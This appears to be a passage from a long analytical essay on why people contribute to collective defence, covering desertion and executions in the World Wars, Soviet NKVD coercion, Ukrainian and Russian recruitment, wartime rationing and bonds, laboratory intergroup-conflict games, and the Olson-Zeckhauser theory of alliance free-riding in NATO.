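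If executions deterred desertion, the next absence should have come later after an execution than after a commutation. Chen found no strong deterrent effect overall. The working paper contains some signs of deterrence, mainly in models where the memory of each execution takes a month or more to fade by half. In those models, executing a soldier instead of commuting his sentence lowered the rate of new absences by 10–15%.

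Executing Irish soldiers increased absence. After the army executed an Irishman, 19% of the next absentees were Irish, compared with 11% after a British execution and 13% after a commutation. The next absence of any kind also came sooner, with the rate of absence roughly tripling in one set of records, doubling in another and rising by half in a third. Chen thinks that many Irish soldiers doubted the army's right to punish them, so executions made them resentful instead of afraid. They had some grounds for doubt. Chen's 2012 draft estimates that courts sentenced one in 300 Irish soldiers to death, compared with one in 2,000 British soldiers, though an official report put the Irish figure at one in 600 recruits. The Irish magazine Village adds that the Irish share of absences after an Irish execution was about 17% before the Easter Rising of 1916 and 23% after it.

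These results have weaknesses. Chen identified Irish soldiers by their surnames and had to estimate when the army commuted each sentence. The records with the largest effect come mostly from a single year. Soldiers also believed throughout the war that deserters faced death, so comparing an execution with a secret commutation measures what one more execution added to that belief, not what would have happened if the army had given up the death penalty. Chen notes that Australian soldiers, whom Australian law protected from execution, had the highest rate of absence. But they also differed from the British in other ways.

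The near certainty of being caught may have deterred desertion more than the firing squad did. In the city of 1,000, a selfish citizen with an 80% chance of punishment will fight if the penalty is a little over 12, but at the Union Army's 40%, the penalty has to be about 25.

### Comrades, belief and terror in the German army

Much of the modern interest in comradeship goes back to *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), by the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who had worked in Allied intelligence and psychological warfare. They drew mainly on interrogations of German prisoners to explain why German units kept fighting when they were plainly losing. They concluded that a soldier fought as long as his squad or platoon, his "primary group", gave him affection and respect and he trusted its officers. Nazi ideas mattered less, and influenced units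 mostly through a minority of committed believers in each. Allied leaflets that attacked Nazism had little effect. The men who deserted had often failed to fit in with their comrades.

Prisoners are an unusual sample, because they had all stopped fighting. They also had good reason to tell their captors that they had fought for their friends and not for Hitler.

The historian Omer Bartov made a different objection in *Hitler's Army* (1991). He argued that divisions on the Eastern Front lost men too fast for primary groups to last, yet fought on for years. He thought that soldiers had absorbed more Nazi belief than Shils and Janowitz allowed, and that terror kept the rest obedient. The German army executed around 15,000 of its own men in the Second World War, compared with 48 in the First. Christoph Rass later studied one infantry division closely and found that its recruits came largely from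 the same region and that many of the wounded returned to their old units. So comradeship may have survived heavy losses better than Bartov supposed.

The German army executed hardly any of its own soldiers from 1914 to 1918, so an army can fight a long war without executing thousands. However, great numbers of German soldiers stopped obeying in the autumn of 1918, while many fought almost to the end in 1945. The comparison is rough, but one possible reason for the difference is that there was more terror in 1945. Another is that soldiers then had more to fear from losing, because they knew what Germany had done in the Soviet Union.

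### The Red Army under its own secret police

The Soviet Union is a good place to study fear as a motive for fighting, because the Red Army had few other ways to motivate its soldiers. It gave no rewards for fighting well, and its men died or moved on too quickly to form lasting bonds. Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2024), in *Fighting for Tyranny*, studied whether Stalin's terror of the 1930s affected how soldiers behaved after the German invasion of 1941.

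They expected the terror to make a soldier who had seen the police arrest his neighbours resent the state and be less willing to fight for it, but also more afraid of what it would do to him if he didn't. If he was inclined to desert, this fear should outweigh his resentment, because the state punished desertion. But the state didn't punish soldiers for doing only what they were ordered to do, so only resentment should affect whether he did more. They therefore expected the terror to reduce both desertion and the number of soldiers who went beyond their orders.

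To test this, Rozenas and colleagues linked the military records of more than 11 million soldiers to over 2 million arrests. They compared men born in the same 25-kilometre-wide square of countryside but with different numbers of arrests near their homes. They also compared men born on either side of a regional border where the police on one side had been much more zealous. The table shows the effect of an increase from 0 to 32 arrests within 10 kilometres of a soldier's birthplace.

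| Outcome | Average for all soldiers | Change, same-square comparison | Change, border comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 points | +6.3 points |
| Missing, surrendered, deserted or punished | 25.6% | −0.4 points | −1.8 points |
| Medal for bravery | 17.9% | −0.7 points | −3.1 points |

All three changes go in the expected direction, though the evidence on flight is the weakest and could more easily be due to chance. Deaths are also a doubtful measure of willingness to fight, because commanders can send men they distrust to the most dangerous places. Rozenas and colleagues answer that officers did not know how many of a soldier's neighbours the police had arrested. They also found the same pattern among men who served in the same unit at the same time.

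*Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov 2025) examines coercion during the war itself. The NKVD, the secret police, posted officers to army divisions, where they could punish deserters without a trial and command "blocking" companies behind the front. Using monthly records of 1,048 divisions, Lyall and Zhukov estimate that doubling the number of these officers lowered the share of a division's losses recorded as missing by 1.4 percentage points and raised the share recorded as dead by 0.5 points. They calculate that this meant about two fewer men missing and three more killed each month. Medals for bravery also became rarer. The NKVD sent more officers to units where it expected trouble, which would tend to hide some of the deterrent effect. The rise in deaths is less certain, because when fewer men go missing, the dead make up a larger share of losses even if no more men die.

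Two divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in 1941 show how coercion could keep soldiers fighting. The 168th had 57 NKVD officers and the 90th had one. Blocking detachments behind the 168th stopped men who were drifting back and returned them to the front, and the division attacked repeatedly. The 90th's soldiers slipped away at night, and its commanders avoided attacking because an advance gave their men more chances to leave. In October, men taken prisoner made up 4% of the 168th's recorded losses and 20% of the 90th's, while the dead made up 34% of the 168th's and 19% of the 90th's.

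Lyall and Zhukov then looked at 526 land battles since 1939. Armies with blocking detachments had fewer men missing and more killed, and lost more men for each enemy they put out of action. States that used such detachments won 28% of their wars, compared with 37% for other states, though the Soviet Union used them and won. Some of the gap may exist because armies that are already losing are more likely to start shooting their own men.

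Fear also stops working when the state can no longer reach people. *What Are We Fighting for?* (2014), a study of loyalty in the Soviet war effort, reports that as the Germans broke through in the summer of 1941, soldiers from the western borderlands, which Stalin had annexed less than two years before, left their posts and went home. Some men from the older Soviet territories did the same.

### Pay, penalties and trust in Ukraine and Russia

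Ukraine mobilised men after Russia's 2022 invasion without setting a date when they could go home. In June 2026, the government began to replace indefinite service with fixed-term contracts (Zakharchenko, 2026, *After Four Years of War, Ukraine Moves to Give Soldiers a Way Out*). It hoped better pay and the new terms would slow desertion, and the contracts guarantee six months away from duty on completion (The Irish Times, 2026, *Ukraine’s army reforms aim to tackle chronic manpower shortage and exhaustion*).

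Only about 8,600 people signed in the first four months. Mukhina (2026), in *Promised discharge, but no trust*, attributes this to soldiers' doubts that the army will let them go. The doubt is reasonable, because a government still at war when a contract ends will have good reason to keep an experienced soldier. Suppose discharge is worth 20 to a man who would lose 10 by signing. If he is sure of discharge, he should sign, but if he thinks there is only a 30% chance that the army will keep its word, the promise is worth 6 and he should refuse. Soldiers have similar reason to doubt that higher pay will last. Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service (Радіо Свобода), in *Що (не) так з «контрактами Федорова»?*, points out that the government raised pay through supplements and left the minimum rate unchanged. A government can usually withdraw a supplement more easily than basic pay.

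Nobody outside the Ukrainian government knows exactly how many soldiers are absent without leave. Ukraine's national police registered 33,800 reports in 18 months and located 12,500 of the men, according to Lenta.ru's *Нацполиция Украины раскрыла данные о числе найденых дезертиров ВСУ* (2026). Lenta.ru is a Russian outlet with an interest in bad news about Ukraine's army, but its figure, about 1,900 reports a month for the whole country, is probably too low. In NV's *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns* (2026), the brigade's commander says that it had up to 380 cases a month when he took over that spring, and one brigade is unlikely to account for a fifth of all absences. When Mykhailo Fedorov became defence minister in January 2026, he told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for some 2 million men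 who had avoided mobilisation.

Punishment is a much weaker deterrent when this many soldiers are absent. If the police figures are any guide, police find fewer than two in five absentees, about the same proportion as the Union Army did, and imprisoning large numbers of them would worsen the country's shortage of soldiers. The brigade commander says that new leadership improved retention, though he is describing his own success. Punishment is also harder to enforce abroad. Myronyshena (2026), in *Ukrainian soldiers use training in Germany to desert*, relays a report in *Die Zeit* that more than 80 soldiers deserted while training in one German state, where Ukrainian police could not follow them. That count is weak evidence of how common such desertions are, because many thousands of Ukrainians have trained in Germany.

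Russia has relied much more on money to recruit. In September 2022 it called up 300,000 reservists, and large numbers of men left the country. After that, the government relied mostly on paid volunteers. By the summer of 2024, a recruit from Moscow could expect about 5.2 million roubles in his first year, roughly five times the average annual wage. This brought in hundreds of thousands of men, which suggests that a high enough wage can raise an army even for a war with very heavy losses. But the men can't leave when they like, because a 2022 decree extended their contracts until the state declares mobilisation over. Lyall and Zhukov also collect reports of Russian officers threatening to shoot soldiers who retreat. Pay alone gives a soldier at the front no reason to attack if he can collect the same money by hiding.

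The war has also brought conscription back to parts of Europe. Lithuania restored it in 2015, after Russia seized Crimea, and Sweden soon followed. Latvia and Croatia have since done the same. Most of these states compel only a small part of each age group and can often fill the places with willing recruits. Denmark holds a lottery when too few people volunteer, and in 2025 it extended the lottery to women. A German law of December 2025 requires young men to answer a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, and offers volunteers about €2,600 a month. If too few volunteer, parliament can vote to make service compulsory. These systems show that people will accept some months of training, but they don't show whether those people would fight.

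### Appeals and compulsion at home

Almost 2.5 million British men volunteered in the First World War before conscription began in 1916, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that large groups never act without force or pay. Many joined "pals" battalions with men from the same town or trade, much as Union soldiers had. But volunteering slowed as casualties rose. In the autumn of 1915 Lord Derby, who ran recruiting, asked men to declare that they would serve when the army called them. Married men held back until the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, promised that single men would go first. About a million single men still did not come forward. Parliament conscripted them in January 1916, keeping the promise to the married men, who had been willing to serve only if others did.

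In both world wars governments also asked citizens to lend them money by buying war bonds. The United States sent film stars and Boy Scouts to sell its Liberty bonds in 1917 and 1918. The economists Sung Won Kang and Hugh Rockoff studied the campaign and concluded that patriotism did rather little to persuade people to accept a lower return, and that the bonds sold mainly because they were tax-free and the central bank supported the market. In the Second World War some 85 million Americans bought bonds. Because a bond is a loan, a buyer gave up much less than a taxpayer who handed over the same sum. The most popular bond turned $18.75 into $25 over ten years, a return of about 2.9% a year.

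Taxes paid for about a quarter of America's spending in the First World War and nearly half in the Second. The number of Americans paying income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945. From 1943 employers withheld the tax from wages, which removed most of the opportunity to free-ride. In Britain, John Maynard Keynes argued in *How to Pay for the War* (1940) that voluntary saving would fall short. He warned that if people kept spending while factories made weapons, prices would rise and the poor would lose most. He proposed that the government make workers save part of their pay and return it to them after the war. The government adopted a smaller version in 1941.

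Food rationing shows most clearly why people can prefer compulsion. In May 1917 George V asked British households to cut their consumption of bread by a quarter. Such appeals helped for a time, but by winter there were long queues, partly because people feared that others would buy everything first. The government began to ration sugar in January 1918 and then meat and butter, and the queues shrank. Rationing prevents greedy households from taking more than their share, which also reassures people who fear that there will be nothing left for them. In the Second World War, Britain started rationing within months. People still traded on the black market, but most accepted the system, in part because it applied to rich and poor alike.

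Voluntary and compulsory methods are hard to compare from this evidence because governments usually turned to compulsion after the need had grown and the most willing people had already given what they could. That timing would make appeals look weaker late in a war. Still, the sequence suggests that appeals can produce a great deal quickly, and that they depend on people not feeling that they are making sacrifices for somebody else's comfort.

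### Consent that depends on others

The political scientist Margaret Levi built a theory on this pattern in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997). She compared how people in six democracies, including Britain, Canada, France and the United States, responded to demands for military service over two centuries. She distinguished people who obey out of habit, those who serve because they believe in the cause, and those who serve only if they benefit personally. She focused on a fourth group, who give what she called contingent consent. They will do their part, even at some loss to themselves, if they think the government is trustworthy and enough other citizens are doing theirs.

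For people who will contribute if they expect others to, war is an assurance game. A penalty for shirking can bring them in even if they don't fear it themselves, because it leads them to expect that their neighbours will contribute too. But a state that breaks its promises or exempts the well connected loses their cooperation, however large the official penalty.

Levi's best evidence comes from Canada. In the First World War, French-speaking Canadians volunteered at a much lower rate than English-speaking ones, and people in Quebec rioted when the government introduced conscription in 1917. French Canadians had long complained of unfair treatment, both in the army and over their language in schools. In the Second World War the government promised not to conscript anyone for service overseas, then in 1942 asked voters to release it from the promise. Most Canadians agreed, but nearly three-quarters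 of voters in Quebec refused. Levi's account fits this well, but so does the simpler explanation that French Canadians felt little attachment to Britain and saw no reason to die for it. Levi can reply that trust explains why they resented being outvoted on a promise made largely to them, but the two communities differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show how much of the gap was due to trust.

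States used to sell exemptions from military service to rich men, but the practice failed because people cared whether the burden was fair as well as how heavy it was. In 1863 a man drafted by the Union could pay $300, about a year's wage for an ordinary worker, instead of serving. An economist might defend the payment, since the state could have used the money to hire a willing substitute. Only 87,000 men paid, according to Costa and Kahn, but the rule helped to provoke deadly riots in New York, and Congress largely abolished it the next year. Levi found that as more men gained the vote, democracies stopped letting anyone buy his way out.

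### Whether fear, loyalty and belief replace or reinforce one another

If fear and loyalty are substitutes, an army with more of one can manage with less of the other. The evidence fits this fairly well, at least for keeping men in the ranks. The Union Army kept nine in ten of its men with weak punishment and strong local ties, while the Red Army held together under terror with few such ties. Similarly, in the city of 1,000, an expected penalty of 4.9 is enough to make a citizen fight if he gives his neighbours' welfare a weight of 0.05, compared with 9.9 if he gives it no weight.

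That calculation assumes that the penalty doesn't change how much he cares about the city, but the Irish executions suggest that it may. If a punishment he thinks unjust halves the weight he gives the city, to 0.025, the state would have to raise the expected penalty from 4.9 to 7.4 to keep him at the wall.

Coercion also depends on loyalty. The Union Army posted guards behind the lines to drive stragglers back, but Costa and Kahn note that the guards were reluctant to shoot men in their own uniform. The NKVD solved this by keeping its officers under separate command. Coercion can in turn support consent, as it did when Britain conscripted single men, provided that people see it as making others do their share.

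Belief seems to matter most when men decide whether to join, and comradeship when they decide whether to stay, although the Union volunteers of 1861 were also less likely to desert later. How much an army can rely on fear depends on what it needs its men to do. An officer can see whether a soldier has left the trench, but he can't easily tell whether the soldier could have done more in an attack. The Soviet evidence fits this, since more repression and more secret police went with fewer missing men but also with fewer medals for brave acts that nobody had ordered.

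## Whether an outside enemy makes people cooperate: laboratory evidence

In a laboratory, researchers can give some groups a rival and others none, while keeping the reward for free-riding the same. They can then measure how much the rival itself leads people to contribute. Army records can't show this, because every army at war has an enemy.

### Two groups in one dilemma

Experiments on whether an outside enemy makes people cooperate usually use the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, a game designed by the psychologist Gary Bornstein. Weisel and Zultan, in *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, used a version with two groups of three. Each player starts with 140 points and decides whether to contribute. Contributing takes 50 points from the player, gives 30 to everyone in his own group, himself included, and takes 30 from everyone in the other group.

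| His two teammates | The player | His points if no rival contributes | His points if all three rivals contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | Contributes | 180 | 90 |
| Contribute | Withholds | 200 | 110 |
| Withhold | Contributes | 120 | 30 |
| Withhold | Withholds | 140 | 50 |

A player always ends up 20 points better off by withholding. But each member of a group gets 40 points more if all three contribute than if none of them does, whatever the rival group does. If everyone in both groups contributes, the two groups' efforts cancel out, and each player gets 90 points instead of the 140 they would get if nobody contributed. The enemy in the city of 1,000 was a fixed danger, but here the rival group's members can also withhold, so withholding is both free-riding on one's own group and a step towards peace.

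A player who contributes gives up 20 points to bring his two teammates 60 in total. If he cares only about his own side, he should contribute when he values a teammate's gain at more than a third of his own, whether or not there is a rival group. If he cares equally about all the other players, he should never contribute, because the rivals would lose 90 points, more than his teammates would gain. So a rival group gives nobody a new reason to contribute unless its presence changes what people care about.

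### The doubling and the decline

In 1994 Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef compared this game with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma that had the same payoffs within the group but no rival. They recruited 90 male students in Jerusalem, who played for a few shekels and couldn't talk to one another. Dengler and Mahl's German lecture slides on the experiment, *Experimentvorstellung*, give an average of 5.47 contributions with a rival group, against 2.37 and 3.07 in two versions without one. The students cooperated almost twice as often when they had a rival, although cooperating paid them no better. Dengler and Mahl say they may have done so because they identified with their group or because they wanted to beat the other one.

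*The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance* (Bornstein and Erev, 1994) found a similar effect outside the laboratory, in a continuing task where people chose how much effort to make. A further experiment suggested that competition worked at least partly by changing people's motives.

The effect may not last. Bornstein, Winter and Goren (1996), in *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, had people play 40 rounds of a game either with or without a rival group. Those with a rival group cooperated more at first, but cooperation fell in both games until the difference disappeared. Simulated players who repeated choices that had earned them high payoffs behaved much the same way.

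This decline supports the starting point of the argument for coercion, that people left to themselves will learn to free-ride. It is a problem for the argument from loyalty, because a contribution helped a player's teammates as much in the last round as in the first. It also shows that repeated dealings can achieve little on their own. The players had forty rounds to respond to one another, but they couldn't discuss their choices or single out a shirker for punishment.

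The decline has two other possible explanations, though. The players may have wanted to contribute only if their teammates did, and given up when some didn't. Or the two groups may have been making peace. Experiments in which players could talk help to distinguish these explanations.

### What groups do when they can talk

In *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, Goren and Bornstein had 120 students play 60 rounds in groups of three. In half of the 20 sessions, the members of each group could talk to each other before every round, but not to the other group. Nobody could enforce a promise. The players learned how many people had contributed but not who, and at the end they collected their pay in sealed envelopes and left one at a time.

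People contributed 63% of the time when they could talk and 25% of the time when they couldn't. Goren and Bornstein point to earlier research in which discussion gave people a sense of belonging to a group and let them make promises, which they tended to keep if they thought others would keep theirs. This gives some support to the view that people can agree to fight and then do so, though it is much easier to keep a promise to two people in the same room than to a city.

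Outcomes varied widely around the 63% average. In four of the ten sessions with talk, both groups eventually contributed nothing or almost nothing. In three others they approached full contribution, and in the remaining three they stayed in between. Over the second half of the game, a session's six players could earn between 540 and 900 points in total. The peaceful sessions earned at least 85% of the 360 points available above the minimum, while the most warlike earned at most 11%.

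The peaceful groups made peace through the threat of retaliation. If nobody in the other group had contributed in the previous round, they contributed 4% of the time, but after even one contribution they did so 86% of the time. To propose peace, a group had to go from three contributors to none in a single round. Smaller reductions mostly failed. In one session, a group dropped from three contributors to one and the other group did the same. This truce held for a while, but then broke down, and the session ended in full-scale conflict.

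Goren and Bornstein think a small gesture failed because it looked like desertion. A group does best to attack if it believes its rival is falling apart, but has a reason to stop if it believes its rival could strike back. So a side that has solved its own free-rider problem may find it easier to make peace, as the trench truces also suggest. In the recorded conversations from the four peaceful sessions, teammates expressed no mistrust of each other.

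When groups can talk, a fall in contributions can mean that they are successfully cooperating with the enemy. This is less likely to explain the decline among players who couldn't talk, because they responded much less sharply to the other group. Disappointment with teammates doesn't explain much either, because these players contributed 20% of the time when neither teammate had contributed in the previous round and only 34% when both had. Contributions in silent groups probably fell simply because people gradually noticed that withholding earned them more. The experiments that allowed talk suggest that small groups can prevent this without coercion.

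*The Effect of Out-Group Competition on Individual Behavior and Out-Group Perception* (Goren, 2001) found that people contributed more when the rival group was more competitive. A government that wants citizens to keep contributing therefore has some reason to keep the enemy looking dangerous.

### Helping one's own side or harming the other

In Bornstein's game nobody can help his own group without hurting the other, so a contributor might be acting out of loyalty or hostility. In 2008 Nir Halevy, Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv added a third choice, a pool that helped a player's own group and harmed nobody. He could still keep his money or pay into a pool that helped his group by the same amount and also harmed the rivals.

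Players who contributed put almost all of their money into the harmless pool. When group members could talk beforehand, they gave more to one another but didn't attack the rivals more. This suggests that people in the original game harmed their rivals mostly because they had no other way to help their own side. Likewise, people may need very little hatred of the besiegers to defend a wall.

*Do we harm others even if we don't need to?* (2015) compared groups that could harm outsiders with groups that couldn't. Contributions of all kinds were 21% higher where harm was possible, and they fell more slowly over the rounds. The difference in average contributions narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but the evidence for the slower decline was stronger. The opportunity to attack may therefore help to sustain cooperation within a group, even if most members would rather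 help one another peacefully.

How much harm people do also depends heavily on the game they are playing. Zizzo's *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* reports a meta-analysis of 95 studies, with 24,086 participants, on harm that brought no financial gain. People did the most harm in vendetta games and the least in social dilemmas, which include the prisoner's dilemma. A war that has already killed people's friends and relatives is probably more like a vendetta, so people might find the harmless pool less attractive after a year of fighting.

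Böhm and colleagues gave American party supporters a game with the same three choices as Halevy's. Measures of the supporters' concern for others explained 21% of the variation in payments to the harmless pool, but predicted payments to the harmful pool poorly. It seems easier to predict who will help their own side than who will attack the other.

### A threat to the group and a threat to each member

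In Bornstein's game, a rival group both threatens the players and gives them somebody to harm. Weisel and Zultan separated the threat from the opportunity to harm by adding a one-sided conflict, in which one group could harm the other but the other could not harm it back. They also described the conflict in two ways. Some of their 444 participants, in Jena, Germany, saw a table in which their payoff depended on the difference between the two groups' contributions. Others read how each contribution would affect each individual. The payoffs were the same under both descriptions, and each participant decided only once.

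| Situation | Contributed, when the instructions compared groups | Contributed, when the instructions described harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group can harm the other | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| Each group can harm the other | 41.7% | 22.2% |
| Own group can harm but is safe | 37.5% | 43.9% |
| Own group is under threat and can't strike back | 60.4% | 26.3% |

When the instructions compared groups, people under threat contributed much more than anyone else. They couldn't have been retaliating, because their contributions had no effect on the attackers. But when each group could harm the other, as in the 1994 experiment, people contributed hardly more than they did with no conflict. The doubling seen in 1994 reappeared only among participants who were especially generous in a separate task. Weisel and Zultan suggest that the Israeli students in the 1994 experiment may have been more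 generous on average.

When the instructions described harm to individuals, the same threat made people contribute less. Weisel and Zultan think that people look after themselves when they feel personally threatened, but do what is good for their group when they feel that the group is threatened. If they are right, a government would do better to warn that the city may fall than to list what the enemy will do to each household.

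One experiment is limited evidence for that conclusion. Each of the eight percentages comes from about 55 people, and the researchers proposed this explanation only after none of the motives they had planned to test could explain the results for individual harm. One set of instructions also used a table while the other explained the effects in words, and some people may simply have found it easier to see what a contribution did to the rivals from the words.

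A sense of threat can also start a war. *What Makes People Go to War?* (2016) reports an experiment in which the wish to protect their own group led people to retaliate, and to attack first when the other group might be dangerous. When the experimenters removed the threat, the groups stayed completely at peace.

### Attackers and defenders

In most wars, one side wants to take something and the other wants to keep it. *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, by De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, models this as a game between three attackers and three defenders. Each player has 20 units to keep or spend on the fight, and any units spent are lost whatever the outcome. If the attackers spend more in total than the defenders, they take everything the defenders have left. Otherwise, all the players keep what they didn't spend.

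A defender gains much less by free-riding here than in Bornstein's game, because he loses his savings if the attack succeeds. Suppose the attackers spend 12 and two of the defenders spend 4 each. The third defender keeps 16 of his 20 if he spends 4, but gets nothing if he spends less. If his teammates spend 12 between them, he can safely keep all 20. The game is similar to the example of the wall that needs 600 defenders, except that nobody knows in advance how much is needed.

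In two experiments with 276 people, almost all defenders spent something, but 23% of attackers spent nothing in one experiment and 31% in the other. Attackers won only 22.5% of the time in the standard version of the game.

Self-interest alone would lead more people to take part in defence than in attack in this game, so wider participation in defence need not mean that people are more loyal when they defend. De Dreu and colleagues calculated an equilibrium for players who care only about their own money, in which an attacker spends nothing 53% of the time and a defender only 1% of the time. Surprisingly many attackers took part, but they still won less often than the 32% that the equilibrium predicts.

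The attackers' main difficulty seems to have been acting together. When players could pay to punish teammates, the share of attackers who spent nothing fell from 23% to 13%, but attackers won no more often. In the other experiment, group members chose one after another and could see what their teammates had done, which raised the attackers' success rate from 20% to 35%. An attack that falls slightly short wastes everything spent on it, so attackers need to know when their teammates will join in.

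De Dreu and colleagues found similar success rates among wolves, companies attempting hostile takeovers and states that wanted to change the status quo. The resemblance is rather loose, at least for states. The researchers counted the aggressor as unsuccessful in 1,057 disputes, but 985 of these were stalemates, and many disputes between states never reach battle.

A larger set of games gives similar results. *Offensive unpredictability and defensive tracking in intergroup conflict show sex-differentiated patterns* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 528 adults who played 24 rounds in all-male or all-female groups. The women defended successfully 81% of the time and the men 74%. Attackers who often spent nothing tended to face weaker defences, and they took more when they won. Defenders may have relaxed when attacks became less frequent, although these are only correlations.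 This would fit Goren's finding that people contribute less when their rivals seem less competitive.

None of these defenders could leave, whereas people in a threatened city often can. *Fight or flight?* reports two experiments that added this option to the attacker-defender game. Whether people stayed to defend depended on how much they would lose, economically and socially, by leaving. So some of the solidarity in the standard game may exist only because the players cannot leave.

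### From a few euros to mortal risk

The players risked very little. In Goren and Bornstein's experiment they earned about $9 on average for up to two hours. De Dreu and colleagues paid €10 for turning up, which players could not lose, and an average of €3.62 for performance. The percentages who contributed are therefore almost useless for predicting how many people would risk their lives in a war. Comparisons between conditions are more useful. If talking to teammates more than doubles contributions when nobody can enforce a promise, it may help soldiers too, though danger could make the effect larger or smaller.

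De Dreu and Triki suggest that people may join in when the threat from another group is moderate, but run or surrender when it is too great. Laboratory experiments can't ethically expose people to that much danger, and the risk of losing a few euros is a poor substitute for the risk of death.

Laboratory groups also differ from armies in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. The groups have only three members, so each person makes a noticeable difference. But the players are usually strangers, and most of these experiments have no officers, letters home or neighbours who would remember a coward. These pressures kept many soldiers in the ranks, so soldiers might well cooperate more than students do.

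The decline in contributions over rounds is also a better guide to some parts of a war effort than to others. A laboratory player who withholds gets more money and plays again, so he can learn that withholding benefits him. Someone who quietly evades a war tax, skips a scrap metal collection or lies in a hole while other riflemen fire can learn in the same way. But a soldier in close formation who runs may die before he learns anything, or start a rout that leaves him worse off.

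The best evidence from people in real danger is still Böhm and colleagues' finding that Nyangatom living near the border were more generous than those further inland. Near the border, 54% of participants had been involved in violent conflict in the previous six months, compared with 16% inland. The difference in generosity is moderate, and more generous people may have been more willing to live near the border or join in the fighting. The researchers measured generosity by asking people to divide resources, so nobody yet knows whether those who gave more would also be slower to flee a fight.

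## Whether allied states free-ride: theory and NATO's record

Allied states have much the same reason to free-ride as the citizens of a threatened city, because each ally's forces help to protect the others. An alliance has far fewer members than a city, which makes it easier to see who is holding back, but it has no government that can tax or conscript them. Its members can also be very unequal. The United States has about half the combined income of NATO, which it founded with Canada and ten European countries in 1949 and which now has 32 members. NATO has published its members' defence spending on a common definition since 1963, so economists have tested the theory on it more than on any other alliance.

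### Two allies and one defence

The economic theory of alliances began in the summer of 1965, when Mancur Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser were working at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND asked them for an argument that would persuade America's allies to spend more on defence. They concluded instead that the allies were giving about as much help as the United States should expect. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalls that their superiors found this result "extremely disappointing".

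In Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), each ally buys defence until its own benefit from another unit equals the cost, ignoring the benefit to its allies. Their forces protect it as its own do, so it buys less when they buy more.

Suppose a large state and a small one face the same enemy, and the large state has twice the people and twice the income. If they have *q* units of defence in total, one more unit is worth 20 − *q* to the large state and half as much, 10 − *q*/2, to the small one. Each unit costs either state 6. Acting alone, the large state would buy 14 units, because 20 − 14 = 6, and the small state would buy 8, because 10 − 8/2 = 6.

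If they form an alliance and keep all 22 units, both will want to cut back. The small state won't pay for anything once the total exceeds 8. The large state will keep the total at 14, where another unit is worth only 3 to the small state. So the large state buys 14 and the small state buys none. The best total for the two together is 16, because at that point another unit is worth 4 to the large state and 2 to the small one, which together equal its cost.

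| Arrangement | Total units protecting each state | Large state pays | Small state pays | Large state's net gain | Small state's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 14 for the large state, 8 for the small | 84 | 48 | 98 | 16 |
| Alliance, each decides for itself | 14 | 84 | 0 | 98 | 91 |
| Alliance, all costs split two to one | 16 | 64 | 32 | 128 | 64 |
| Alliance, only the last two units split two to one | 16 | 92 | 4 | 100 | 92 |

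The small state would refuse to split all the costs, because it does much better by free-riding. But both states gain if the large one keeps buying 14 units and they split the cost of two more. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended this kind of agreement, in which allies share the cost of additional forces in the same proportions as they share the benefit. NATO does something similar with its common funds, which members pay into by a formula based on national income. But these funds came to only about €4.6 billion in 2025, well under 1% of what the allies spent on defence.

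The example exaggerates free-riding, because a state that gets 14 units free is richer than before and would probably spend some of what it saves on more defence. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore expected small allies to pay something, though less than their proportional share. They also defined the "larger" ally as the one that values defence more, which need not be the richer one. If the enemy's army moved up to the small state's border, and another unit became worth 14 − *q*/2 to that state, it would buy 16 units and the large state would stop paying.

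The large state may want to threaten to leave its ally undefended by buying nothing. If the small state believed the threat, it would buy 8 units itself, and the large state would gain 128 instead of 98. But the small state can refuse to buy any either. With no defence, the large state gives up a gain of 98 and the small state gives up only 16, so the large state is likely to give in first. Olson and Zeckhauser thought the United States was in this position. If it disarmed to make its allies pay, it might lose its own independence, and if it let one of them fall, the Soviet Union would become stronger.

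### The 1964 figures and private benefits

If the theory is right, larger allies should on average spend a larger share of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser checked this for the 14 members that had armed forces in 1964. The United States spent 9.0% of its national income. Luxembourg, whose income was about a thousandth as large, spent 1.7%. Across all 14, the rank correlation between income and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. A correlation this high would arise by chance less than one time in twenty.

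The result depends heavily on two countries. Without the United States, the correlation among the other 13 falls to 0.36, which could easily be chance. Without Portugal, it rises to 0.73. Portugal had the second-lowest income and the second-highest share, 7.7%, because it was fighting to keep its African colonies.

Olson and Zeckhauser's main qualification is that allies free-ride less when their forces also bring them private benefits. They illustrated this with Portugal, which raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola and, in doing so, added to NATO's strength. An alliance may therefore end up with larger forces if its members distrust one another, because each also arms against its allies, though they will coordinate less well. Greece and Turkey, both NATO members since 1952, are the usual example.

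The other qualification is that in all-out war a government may want so much more defence that it does not cut its own effort when an ally's forces grow. As the United States mobilised between 1941 and 1944, Britain could rely on more and more allied strength, yet it maintained or even increased its own war effort. Another possible reason is that American forces made British ones more useful, because together they could invade France, which Britain could not have done alone.

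Later economists, led by Todd Sandler, developed the point about private benefits into the *joint-product* model, in which military spending produces both public goods for the whole alliance and benefits for only the country that pays. The original model assumes that any ally's forces can replace any other's, so only their combined effort matters. That is roughly true of a nuclear missile that deters attacks on Oslo and Rome alike, but less true of troops, who can't defend both cities at once. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick list territorial defence, colonial wars and the quarrel between Greece and Turkey as cases where one ally's forces are a poor substitute for another's.

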